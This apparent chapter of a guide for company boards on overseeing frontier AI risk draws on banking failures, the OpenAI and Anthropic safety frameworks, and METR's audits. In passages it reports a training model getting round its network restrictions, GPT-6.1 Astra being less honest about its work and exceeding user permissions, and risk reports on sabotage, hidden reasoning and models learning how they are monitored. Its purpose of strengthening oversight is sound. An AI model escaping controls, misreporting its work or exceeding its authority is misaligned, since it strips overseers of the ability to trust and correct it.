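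The highest score counts because results vary a little between attempts. Suppose a model would score above the limit of 50 in 60% of attempts. If staff could test it three times and report only the lowest score, they would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³) of reporting a score within the limit without falsifying anything.

Counting the highest score has the opposite fault. A model that would go over the limit in only 40% of attempts has the same 78% chance of triggering a breach in three tests. Some stops will therefore be false alarms, but a few days of idle chips are much easier to recover from than a missed breach. Because false alarms may make staff reluctant to run more tests, the board should fix a minimum number of tests and not blame anyone for a false alarm.

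### Events that cannot wait for the quarter

The fifth assumption behind a treasury report is that the company has time to act and can survive the loss. Even if directors received the quarterly page on the last day of the quarter, they would learn of a randomly timed event about six and a half weeks after it happened, on average. That delay is acceptable for a slow rise in costs. But an AI agent can break into another company's systems in hours, so directors also need separate reports triggered by events.

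OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its own models. According to Help Net Security, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Likely violations of the most important security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

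This rule is sensible because it lets the people on duty stop the activity without first finding a director, who could do little in half an hour. The directors' job is to approve the rule beforehand and check afterwards whether staff followed it.

On 20 September 2026, a model in training that was supposed to be offline got round its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The alert was well within OpenAI's target, but the stop seems to have taken much longer than the rule was meant to allow, unless staff had reason to think it was a false alarm. A board report should give both times, because "detected in 15 minutes" sounds as though the danger had ended by then.

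Some harms can't be undone, even if they are reported quickly. A company can move a deposit to another bank or withdraw a model from its app, but it can't recall a model's weights once it has published them, or take back instructions for a weapon once an attacker has them. Directors therefore need to approve in advance any decision that could lead to such harm.

The *Preparedness Framework* requires OpenAI to sufficiently reduce the risks from a model at the High level before deploying it. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. This is sensible because a model that capable could do harm during training.

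Requiring approval beforehand can cause delays because boards meet only a few times a year, and directors who vote on every model may start approving whatever managers put in front of them. The board in the invented example could limit its votes to three decisions: publishing a model's settings, using a model that has scored above 50, and giving a model with strong hacking skills access to the internet. It could let the committee decide urgent cases within 48 hours, but not whether to lift the stop after a breach. If the committee doesn't answer in time, the activity should wait.

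### How JPMorgan halved its reported risk

Limits and breach procedures work only if people don't change the measure when it gives an unwelcome result. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost more than $6 billion on one set of trades, despite having many limits and a large staff to monitor them.

Some of JPMorgan's most important limits used value at risk, the loss that investments should exceed only rarely. The bank calculated it for one day at 95%, so losses should have exceeded it on about one trading day in 20. To estimate such a figure, analysts can apply the price changes from each of the last 200 days to today's investments and rank the resulting gains and losses. The value at risk is the loss that was exceeded on only 10 of those days. It does not show how large the losses were on those 10 days.

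The trades were in contracts whose value depended on how likely companies were to default on their debts. A small team made them in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations described the trades in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), named after the "London Whale", a nickname for one of the traders.

In January 2012 these trades took the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million. Senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month, the investment office began using a new model. For 27 January, the office's value at risk was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. This ended the breach, though the traders had not reduced their risk. By the end of March they had roughly tripled the face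 value of the portfolio's contracts, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

The bank's own investigation later found mistakes in the new model. Staff copied figures by hand between spreadsheets, and one formula divided a change in rates by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives the correct answer of about 9.5%. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives about 4.8%. This error made prices look about half as volatile as they were.

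Other measures did give warnings. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the investment office's risk limits and advisory levels in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly ignored them or raised the limits. In February, when another measure suggested the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, a risk manager wrote that the numbers looked like "garbage", but the actual loss was at least $6.2 billion.

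In April JPMorgan reported an average value at risk of $67 million for the investment office in the first quarter. On 10 May it returned to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. A director who had seen figures from both models in January could have asked why the reported risk had halved while the trades were growing.

### How Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups in California, failed in March 2023. While interest rates were low, it had invested much of a large inflow of new deposits in long-term securities, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). These securities lose value when interest rates rise, because new ones pay more.

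The bank's board had set limits on this risk. One limit used the economic value of equity, which is roughly what the bank's assets are worth today minus what its debts are worth. Managers estimate how far this value would fall if interest rates rose, and the estimate depends heavily on how long they expect customers to keep their deposits in the bank.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. If rates rise by one percentage point, its bonds lose about 5%, or $5 billion. But the bank also saves about 1% of the value of its deposits for each year they stay at the old, lower rate.

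| Assumed stay of deposits | Loss on bonds | Benefit from cheap deposits | Fall in equity value | Limit of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | $3.2bn (32%) | Breach |
| 4 years | $5.0bn | $3.6bn | $1.4bn (14%) | Within limit |

Changing the assumption from two years to four ends the breach without the bank selling a bond or keeping a single extra customer.

Silicon Valley Bank made a change of this kind in April 2022. The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had breached its long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. The bank responded by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay instead of managing the risk. Over the same period, it removed hedges that would have protected it if rates rose. Rates were already rising, which gives customers a reason to move their money sooner.

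On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it was selling securities and needed new capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the managers, the board and its own supervisors. The supervisors had at least seen a warning. An internal report for the last quarter of 2021 recorded that the bank had exceeded its limits for economic value of equity, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. The directors did not receive adequate information about the bank's weaknesses, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's (2023) summary of the review. They also failed to hold managers accountable. Better reporting against the board's limits might not have been enough, because those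 limits gave it only a partial view of the danger.

### A changed measure is a reportable event

Both banks changed a measure while they were in breach, and each change reduced the reported risk. A board can protect itself by requiring managers to report any change to a measure or limit. Managers should show the old and new results side by side, name who asked for the change, and state whether the company was near or over the limit at the time.

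Suppose the invented developer's next model completes 52 of the 100 tasks, which breaches the limit of 50%. The testers then decide that 20 of the tasks are unrealistic and remove them. The model had completed 16 of those, so its score is now 36 out of 80, or 45%. Directors would not learn of the breach from a page that showed only "45, limit 50". If the page showed "52 on the old test, 45 on the new one", a director with no technical training could ask why the testers had removed those 20 tasks that week.

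The testers could be right about the tasks. Developers often have good reasons to change a test, especially when models become too good at the old one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains that it worried about contamination, which usually means a model has already seen the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. A ban on changes would have left OpenAI with a test that could no longer show any progress.

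The board in this example could adopt three conditions for changing a measure. The committee hears of every change within a week, the quarterly page shows both versions of the measure for at least two quarters, and only the board, not a new measure, can end a breach that the old measure revealed. The same conditions should apply to changes in limits. If the head of safety proposes raising the limit from 50 to 60 because of better safeguards, the directors should see evidence that the safeguards work, preferably before anyone knows what the next model will score.

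### Anthropic's move to "strong arguments"

Anthropic changed its limits openly. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy tied safeguards to levels of dangerous ability. If a model was about to reach the next level and the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training and deployment. This worked much like the invented developer's hard limit, except that the levels were descriptions of abilities rather than scores.

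Version 3.0 recommends a different standard for the whole industry. A developer whose models exceed certain levels of ability should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to work towards this standard but does not commit to meeting it alone. Anthropic kept some firm commitments, such as maintaining its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. As Williams and Freund point out, it did not lower any safeguard already in place.

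Anthropic's defenders give several reasons for the change. The thresholds proved more ambiguous than the company had expected, since tests could fail to show clearly whether a model near a threshold had crossed it. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because that could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. JPMorgan's traders had a similar reason to prefer a lower figure.

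They also argue that if Anthropic paused alone, it could lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. The old commitment was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund thought a pause was already unlikely. They were unhappy with the change at first but decided it was better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it wouldn't keep.

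Critics reply that a company can nearly always produce an argument that satisfies itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz presumes that Anthropic will judge the strength of its own arguments. He points out that the old levels were meant to bind the company, so that it would either have to do something expensive or admit that it had not. In his reading, the new policy requires nothing before a release. Others had relied on the old promise, and Williams and Freund worry that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

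The February version also removed the lower of the old policy's two thresholds for automated research, which applied to a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. It kept the higher threshold, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress, defined as fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Directors could have used the lower threshold as an early warning. Mowshowitz wanted another threshold between what Anthropic's models could already do and the very high one that remained.

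The defenders are probably right that a threshold nobody can measure makes a poor limit. But a company that replaces the threshold with an argument still has an incentive to avoid declaring a breach, because the same people still want approval to proceed. A board can reduce that incentive by giving the decision to somebody whose project doesn't depend on it. This wouldn't solve the problem of competitors, which Anthropic's directors can't solve alone.

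The change also makes a non-specialist director's job harder, because a strong argument may run to many pages, while whether a model has crossed a threshold can be answered briefly. It would help to borrow a practice from OpenAI's framework. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. The invented board could ask for three such conditions with every argument and treat each as an early warning. For example, an argument that a model is safe because it can't work unsupervised for more than a day would need a new review once the model could work for two days.

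Mowshowitz would also require the board to explicitly approve any substantial increase in capabilities, much as Williams and Freund suggested. Directors would then have to accept or reject the argument before the release.

### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI's internal standards stopped a release. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the first Astra model, in October. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, it announced that it would not.

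Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Wall Street Journal's report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons for the decision. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also worse at asking permission before carrying on with tasks, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

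Jain said OpenAI wanted a model that kept working when a task became difficult, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to go beyond what its user has allowed. GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models. However, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting on its work.

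These statements don't give the bar as a number, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. But the comparison with its predecessor suggests a limit any board could understand: a new model must not be less honest or less obedient than the last one. Staff could apply this limit without agreeing on how much dishonesty would be catastrophic. However, they should compare each model with the best earlier one. If the invented developer allowed every new model to be one point worse than the last, its models could become five points worse over five releases without a breach.

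The decision is good evidence that safety staff at OpenAI could stop a commercially valuable model. It is weaker evidence that they could do so however large the commercial loss, because OpenAI expected its next models to be even more capable, which made this one easier to give up.

Much less is known about the board's role. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* (2024) that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch over safety concerns. That year the committee reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1, and OpenAI said the committee would keep receiving regular reports on current and future models. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the committee's authority covers the whole company.

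Jain's statements and the Journal's report don't mention the committee. The directors may have reviewed the test results, heard about the decision afterwards or pressed for it themselves. The committee's role may have made little difference in this case, because the managers chose the safer course. It would have mattered far more if the managers had wanted to release the model despite the test results. A rule requiring the committee's approval for any release that falls short of the company's own standard would cover that case.

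## Checking that the report is true

A limit protects a company only if the figure reported against it is right. The sixth assumption behind a treasury report is that the people who report do not set their own limits or check their own figures. At the invented developer, the board approves the limits. Finding someone independent to check the figures is harder, because the people who best understand a test of an AI model are often the ones who designed it.

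### Four levels of checking

Large companies usually check important figures at several levels. The team that runs the activity checks them first. The invented developer's filter engineers, for instance, send test requests through their own filter every day. They notice faults soonest, but they also have the most reason to play them down. A separate risk team, whose staff don't build or sell the models, then repeats some of the checks and reports to the chief executive.

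Internal auditors are employees too, but they report to a committee of the board and not to the managers whose work they check. The committee should also decide the chief auditor's pay and dismissal, because otherwise the auditors have little independence from those managers. Outside reviewers don't risk losing a job at the company, but they see only what it chooses to show them.

Anthropic used some of these levels in 2025 for a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by an internal team and one by METR. Neither came from an internal audit department that reports to the board.

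Extra levels help only if they look at different evidence. Suppose each of the four levels misses a certain kind of fault 20% of the time. If their checks are independent, all four will miss it only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). But if they all read the same log, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the figure could be close to 20%. For example, while Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, the contractors' platforms produced no alerts, so four departments could all have checked the alerts and missed the fault.

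### Three questions a checker can answer

The invented developer's testing team reports that the new model scored 41 on the dangerous-capability test, and concludes that the present safeguards are strong enough. A checker could ask three different questions about this:

| Question | How to check | Invented finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team follow the procedure? | Compare the test records with the written plan | Yes. It ran all 100 tasks with the approved tools |
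| Is the figure accurate? | Read the model's work on the tasks it failed | No. The grading program rejected three correct answers, so the score is 44 |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Ask what the model could do in other conditions | Not yet. The team used only basic tools |

Better tools added 6 points to this model's score when the testers tried them. Another 6 points would take the corrected score to 50 and leave no headroom.

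An auditor who answered only the question about procedure could truthfully tell the board that the test had passed its audit. Non-specialist directors are likely to take this to mean that the model is safe, so they should ask which question the auditor answered.

### What exists in place of audit standards

Financial auditors work to detailed published standards. In the United States, a public body writes the standards for audits of listed companies and inspects the audit firms. An auditor can't own shares in a client or be married to one of its directors. The board's audit committee hires the auditor. Each audit ends with one of a few standard opinions, which mean the same thing at every company. First Brands shows that these rules can fail, but directors at least know what the auditor was supposed to do.

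No comparable standards exist for AI risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

Cotra would like outside investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can. Other researchers could then judge the investigators as well as the company, which would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring friendly investigators. This seems right for the public. A board's task is easier in one respect, because its members can read confidential evidence that a company would never publish.

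METR, a nonprofit, has developed some working habits that resemble standards, though they don't bind other reviewers. It grades each problem it finds in a risk report as minor, significant or critical, and a critical problem is one likely to affect the main conclusion. It also discloses whether the company removed anything important from METR's review. METR has also tried examining several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is based on a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and it covers the risks from AI agents that the companies used internally.

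### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk documents between October 2025 and October 2026:

| Published | Subject | What METR could see | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Agreed it was very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other private material | Agreed it was very low but not negligible |
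| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February Risk Report | Private material, some of it from an earlier review | Agreed it was very low, but not because of the report |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August Risk Report | The internal version of the report | Best guess that it was low |

METR agreed with Anthropic four times, but its reasons for agreeing changed a great deal and became less reassuring. A director who read only the last column would miss that change.

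The first review took about ten weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that the argument depended on. One was that training had not pushed the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The invented developer's penalty for shortcuts caused the same kind of problem.

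METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers, to see whether theirs matched. It had managed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had effectively gone into the models. An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, the final review listed three significant problems and nine minor ones, some of them new.

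In March, METR found that several of the supporting claims about Claude Opus 4.6 were weak without more analysis. Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected they had missed more. METR (2026) also drew on its own measurements of the model, so it did not depend entirely on what Anthropic supplied. But METR was confident partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Directors deciding whether to release a model don't yet have that kind of evidence.

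### The right answer for the wrong reasons

The May review is the most useful of the four for a board because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but found its support inadequate. Anthropic had concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

Some of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how staff used the model. METR objected that the survey included too few people, that the answer options were too coarse, and that its framing could have influenced the results. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

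One missing answer can matter in a small survey. Suppose the invented developer asks 16 randomly chosen researchers whether its model could do a junior colleague's job. Fifteen say no and one doesn't answer, but the managers report 16 noes. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, 16 noes would be consistent with up to about 17% of all researchers thinking the model could do the job. If the missing answer would have been yes, the figure rises to about 26%.

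METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic had concentrated on models that could automate research completely, but a model could speed up research enough to be dangerous before it reached that point. METR later estimated that the pace of research at Anthropic had doubled, even though research there was not yet completely automated.

If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field. A director who heard only that "METR agrees the risk is very low" would have assumed that Anthropic's method was sound. The company might then have used the same method on its next model, for which the risk could be higher.

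METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for planned corrections. It recommends reading the first. Directors should also ask for the first version of any outside review, since the later one may not show what managers had to correct.

### What the word "low" left out

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the rating that Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low". The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

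METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

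A hypothetical example shows why the reason for a low rating matters. Two companies both rate the risk of sabotage "low" because only 0.5% of their model's attempts would succeed. At the first company, the model is skilled enough to do serious damage in 1% of attempts, and safeguards stop half of those. At the second, the model is skilled enough in 50% of attempts, but safeguards stop 99% of those. If both companies then build a model that is skilled enough in 80% of attempts, and their safeguards work as well as before, 40% of attempts will succeed at the first company and 0.8% at the second.

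As METR described it, Anthropic was closer to the company with weak safeguards. Its rating depended on limits that each new model could remove, and its models were improving faster than before. The director who saw only "low" would have missed the strongest reason to spend money on safeguards before the next model arrived.

Even the table of contents of Anthropic's August report is more informative than the rating. Its headings call severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment "very unlikely", but safeguards against it only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Four more headings list ways the assessment could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports the company's further caveat that models may understand more about how staff monitor them than researchers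 think.

The report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may well have caught some errors, but a board should not count it as an independent check, because the assessment is about whether models like Claude can be trusted.

On 5 November METR published a fifth review, which covered the August report's section on automated research. It again agreed that the risk had been low. But in a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR wrote that the public version "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. Sam McCandlish, who is in charge of carrying out Anthropic's safety policy, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help competitors speed up too. That may well be a good reason to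 keep the details from the public.

### Six researchers inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR much the same access as its employees. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools. They can publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though the company can remove certain kinds of information only, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

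METR can also tell the public what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Another reviewer, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, conducts narrower reviews and needs permission to publish them. The phrase "reviewed by outside experts" in a board paper could refer to either arrangement.

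Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed the access but thought the comparison worked against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that keeping up with the company's documents would take most of their time and that something would go unreviewed.

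A rough calculation supports Krell. METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models took four researchers eleven weeks, or 44 person-weeks if they worked on it full time. Six people who each work 46 weeks a year have 276 person-weeks, enough for about six investigations of that size. Anthropic could easily give them more than six large questions in a year.

Whether six people can find a problem also depends on how common it is. If each reads one transcript a minute for eight hours, together they can read 2,880 in a day, which gives them about a 94% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 1 transcript in 1,000. But Anthropic's wider search for attacks on outside systems covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found only four incidents. The METR team would need more than 600 working years to read them all. To find dangers this rare, it has to rely on software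 to choose what to read, and it should test that software too.

A small team can still improve a company's own checking. Anthropic corrected its answer about training in 2025 because METR asked for details, and it found its fourth cybersecurity incident after gathering transcripts for METR. In both cases, Anthropic's staff found the error themselves when they knew an outsider would look.

Critics also question METR's independence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

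A researcher who co-wrote METR's study received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR has since changed its rules to require a researcher in that position to step aside. AI companies don't pay METR for its work, but they give it free use of their models. METR also published awkward findings about Anthropic in May, October and November, which is better evidence of independence than any policy. But Anthropic, unlike a bank under examination, can still end the arrangement.

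### The dispute over the Accord's auditors

Critics object that the White House Accord sets no standard for how independent a company's outside auditor must be or how much the auditor must examine. One of them, the head of Schellman, has a commercial interest because the firm sells such assessments, but the objection is fair. The Accord calls only for checking whether a company's controls work as intended, so an auditor could confirm that every filter works without examining whether the company's conclusions about risk follow from its evidence.

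Opinions differ widely on how independent an evaluator must be, as Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a large consulting company, shows. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate an AI company from the inside while doing other significant business with it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence as a requirement for evaluators and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

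Payment alone doesn't show that a reviewer lacks independence, because companies pay their financial auditors too. The joint business is a bigger concern, because a harsh review might endanger a partnership worth far more to Accenture than the review. But a consulting company can supply hundreds of people, while METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. For now, boards may have to choose between reviewers with few business ties and reviewers with enough staff.

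The invented developer's board could use both a consulting company and a nonprofit. The consultants could check procedures and recount figures, which takes many people but less judgement, while the nonprofit examined whether the most important conclusions followed from the evidence. The board's committee, not the managers, should choose both reviewers, agree what they will examine and receive their findings first. Only the committee should be able to dismiss the reviewers.

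### What staff can tell the board

Employees know things that no reviewer has thought to ask about. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had used the company's internal channels to report a sabotage-related breach of its safety policy. Anthropic said it had received no such reports. That answer is reassuring only if staff believe they can report a problem without losing their jobs.

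OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in October 2026. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how this was done. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

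Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a rule while raising a genuine concern. OpenAI's directors are better able to judge, because they can ask for the investigation's evidence and hear from the researchers directly.

The effect on other staff may matter more to a board than the dispute itself. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the same week and blamed the industry's culture. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees with Robinson that rules will not work without a safety culture, because people determined to get round a rule can usually find a way.

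Suppose staff at the invented developer send the board's committee nine safety concerns in one quarter. The company then dismisses a safety researcher, and staff send only two the next quarter. The drop could mean that the company has become safer or that staff are afraid to raise concerns. The committee could find out more by interviewing a few randomly chosen employees without managers present. It could also require managers to get its approval before dismissing anyone who tests models or has recently raised a safety concern. The company could still suspend that person's access to sensitive information immediately.

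### What each page should state

A note of a few lines at the foot of each board page would tell directors how far to rely on it. It should state:

1. who produced the figures, who checked them and whom the checker reports to;
2. whether the checker looked at the procedure, the accuracy of the figures or the conclusion;
3. what evidence the checker saw, and what the company withheld;
4. who chose and paid the checker, and who could change or block the findings;
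5. what the checker disputed or could not verify;
6. why the checker accepted the conclusion, and what would make it out of date.

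## Reading and questioning the report without technical training

The hypothetical developer's directors receive three pages every quarter, on training runs, deployments and compute contracts. Each page ends with a note on who checked the figures. A director can read all three in half an hour, but it takes longer to work out what to ask, get useful answers and make sure that action follows.

### Before the meeting

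Managers should send the report a week early so that directors can compare it with last quarter's and mark every figure and phrase that has changed. Lines that stayed the same may matter too. If customers used the models twice as much but the number of near misses stayed at 12, the monitors may be missing more than before.

Each director then sends the committee's chair two or three questions before discussing them with colleagues. Otherwise the directors may all focus on whatever the first speaker raised, and a quieter director's worry may never come up.

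At the meeting, managers should assume that everybody has read the pages. Suppose the committee has 90 minutes and ten questions. If managers spend 20 minutes presenting each of the three pages, directors have three minutes for each question. Without the presentations, they have nine minutes, which is enough for a follow-up.

### Ten questions and their answers

None of these questions requires technical knowledge. The answers are invented, like the developer.

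| Question | A good answer | A bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in how you measured this? | "The grading program had rejected three correct answers. The score is 44, not 41." | "We refined the methodology." |
| What is not on the list? | "We can't explain 4% of our chip-hours. Last quarter it was 6%." | "The register is comprehensive." |
| Who disagreed? | "Two testers wanted to wait for a retest. You have their note." | "The team is fully aligned." |
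| What result would have stopped us? | "Any score above 50. We wrote that down before the test." | "We would have looked at everything in the round." |
| How hard did you look? | "We staged 50 incidents, and the monitors caught 45." | "We have seen no cause for concern." |
| Who gets hurt if you are wrong? | "Hospital patients, and we couldn't undo it." | "There could be some reputational damage." |
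| How long before we reach the limit? | "Seven weeks if scores rise as fast as last quarter, and half that if progress doubles." | "We have comfortable headroom." |
| Who could stop this tonight? | "The engineer on duty. We practised in May, and it took 40 minutes." | "We have robust escalation procedures." |
| What did you get wrong last time? | "We forecast a score of 40 at most." | "Nothing material." |
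| How long could we afford to wait? | "Nine months, even with revenue a third below plan." | "A delay would hand the market to our competitors." |

A director can't check the bad answers, though they may all be true. Each good answer contains a number, a date or a document that somebody could look up, or names a harm the directors can weigh for themselves. "We don't know, but we'll tell you by the 20th" is also a good answer, as long as someone writes down the date.

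A director who doesn't understand a term can ask what it means for the people involved. If a manager reports that a filter has "95% recall", the director can keep asking until the manager explains that the filter misses one in 20 of the harmful attempts it checks. Asking can feel embarrassing in a room full of engineers, but other directors probably want to know too.

Managers will soon learn what good answers sound like, so the committee should ask to see the evidence for some of their answers. Suppose it checks one of the ten answers, picked at random, each quarter. A manager who gives the same false answer every quarter has a 10% chance of being found out each time, but a 57% chance over two years (1 − 0.9⁸). If the committee checks two answers a quarter, the two-year chance rises to 83%.

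### Private conversations

People are less likely to contradict a chief executive who is listening. The invented developer's committee therefore spends 20 minutes of every meeting alone with the head of safety and another 20 alone with the outside reviewer. These sessions should happen even when nobody has asked for one, because a request from the head of safety would look like an accusation.

The committee can ask the head of safety and the reviewer the same questions and compare their answers. It can ask whether anybody asked them to change a figure or soften a sentence, and what they wanted in the report that isn't there. If the head of safety worries most about internal use and the reviewer worries most about the filter, the directors have learned something that neither would necessarily have put in writing. Managers must have a chance to answer, so the directors should then raise any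 important concern with the chief executive, if possible without naming who raised it.

The committee could also hire its own technical adviser, who would read the long documents behind the three pages and suggest questions. The adviser shouldn't write the company's pages or sell the company anything else. At $5,000 a day for 40 days, this would cost the invented developer $200,000 a year, about as much as its training chips cost in an hour and a half. The main danger is that directors stop thinking for themselves and just ask whether the adviser is happy. The chair can reduce this risk by collecting the directors' own questions before circulating the adviser's.

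### What the minutes should record

"The committee noted the report" is a poor minute because nobody can tell from it what the directors knew or decided. The invented developer's secretary might write this instead:

*The committee allowed the next training run to start, on condition that staff test the model every week. One director voted against, because the retest with better tools was unfinished. The head of safety will report the result by 20 October. The committee will reconsider if the score passes 47.*

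This minute records the decision, the objection, the person responsible and what would reopen the question. The next set of papers should begin with the unfinished tasks from the last set, including any that are overdue.

Company lawyers may prefer shorter minutes because shareholders can use minutes as evidence in court. But minutes that record no discussion of a risk can also hurt directors, as they did at Blue Bell.

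### Risk managers at banks

Nobody has run an AI developer's board this way for long enough to show whether it works. There is much more research on banks, but most of it is about who sits on the board and who manages risk. The studies below didn't measure the length or quality of board papers, so they don't show whether five pages work better than fifty.

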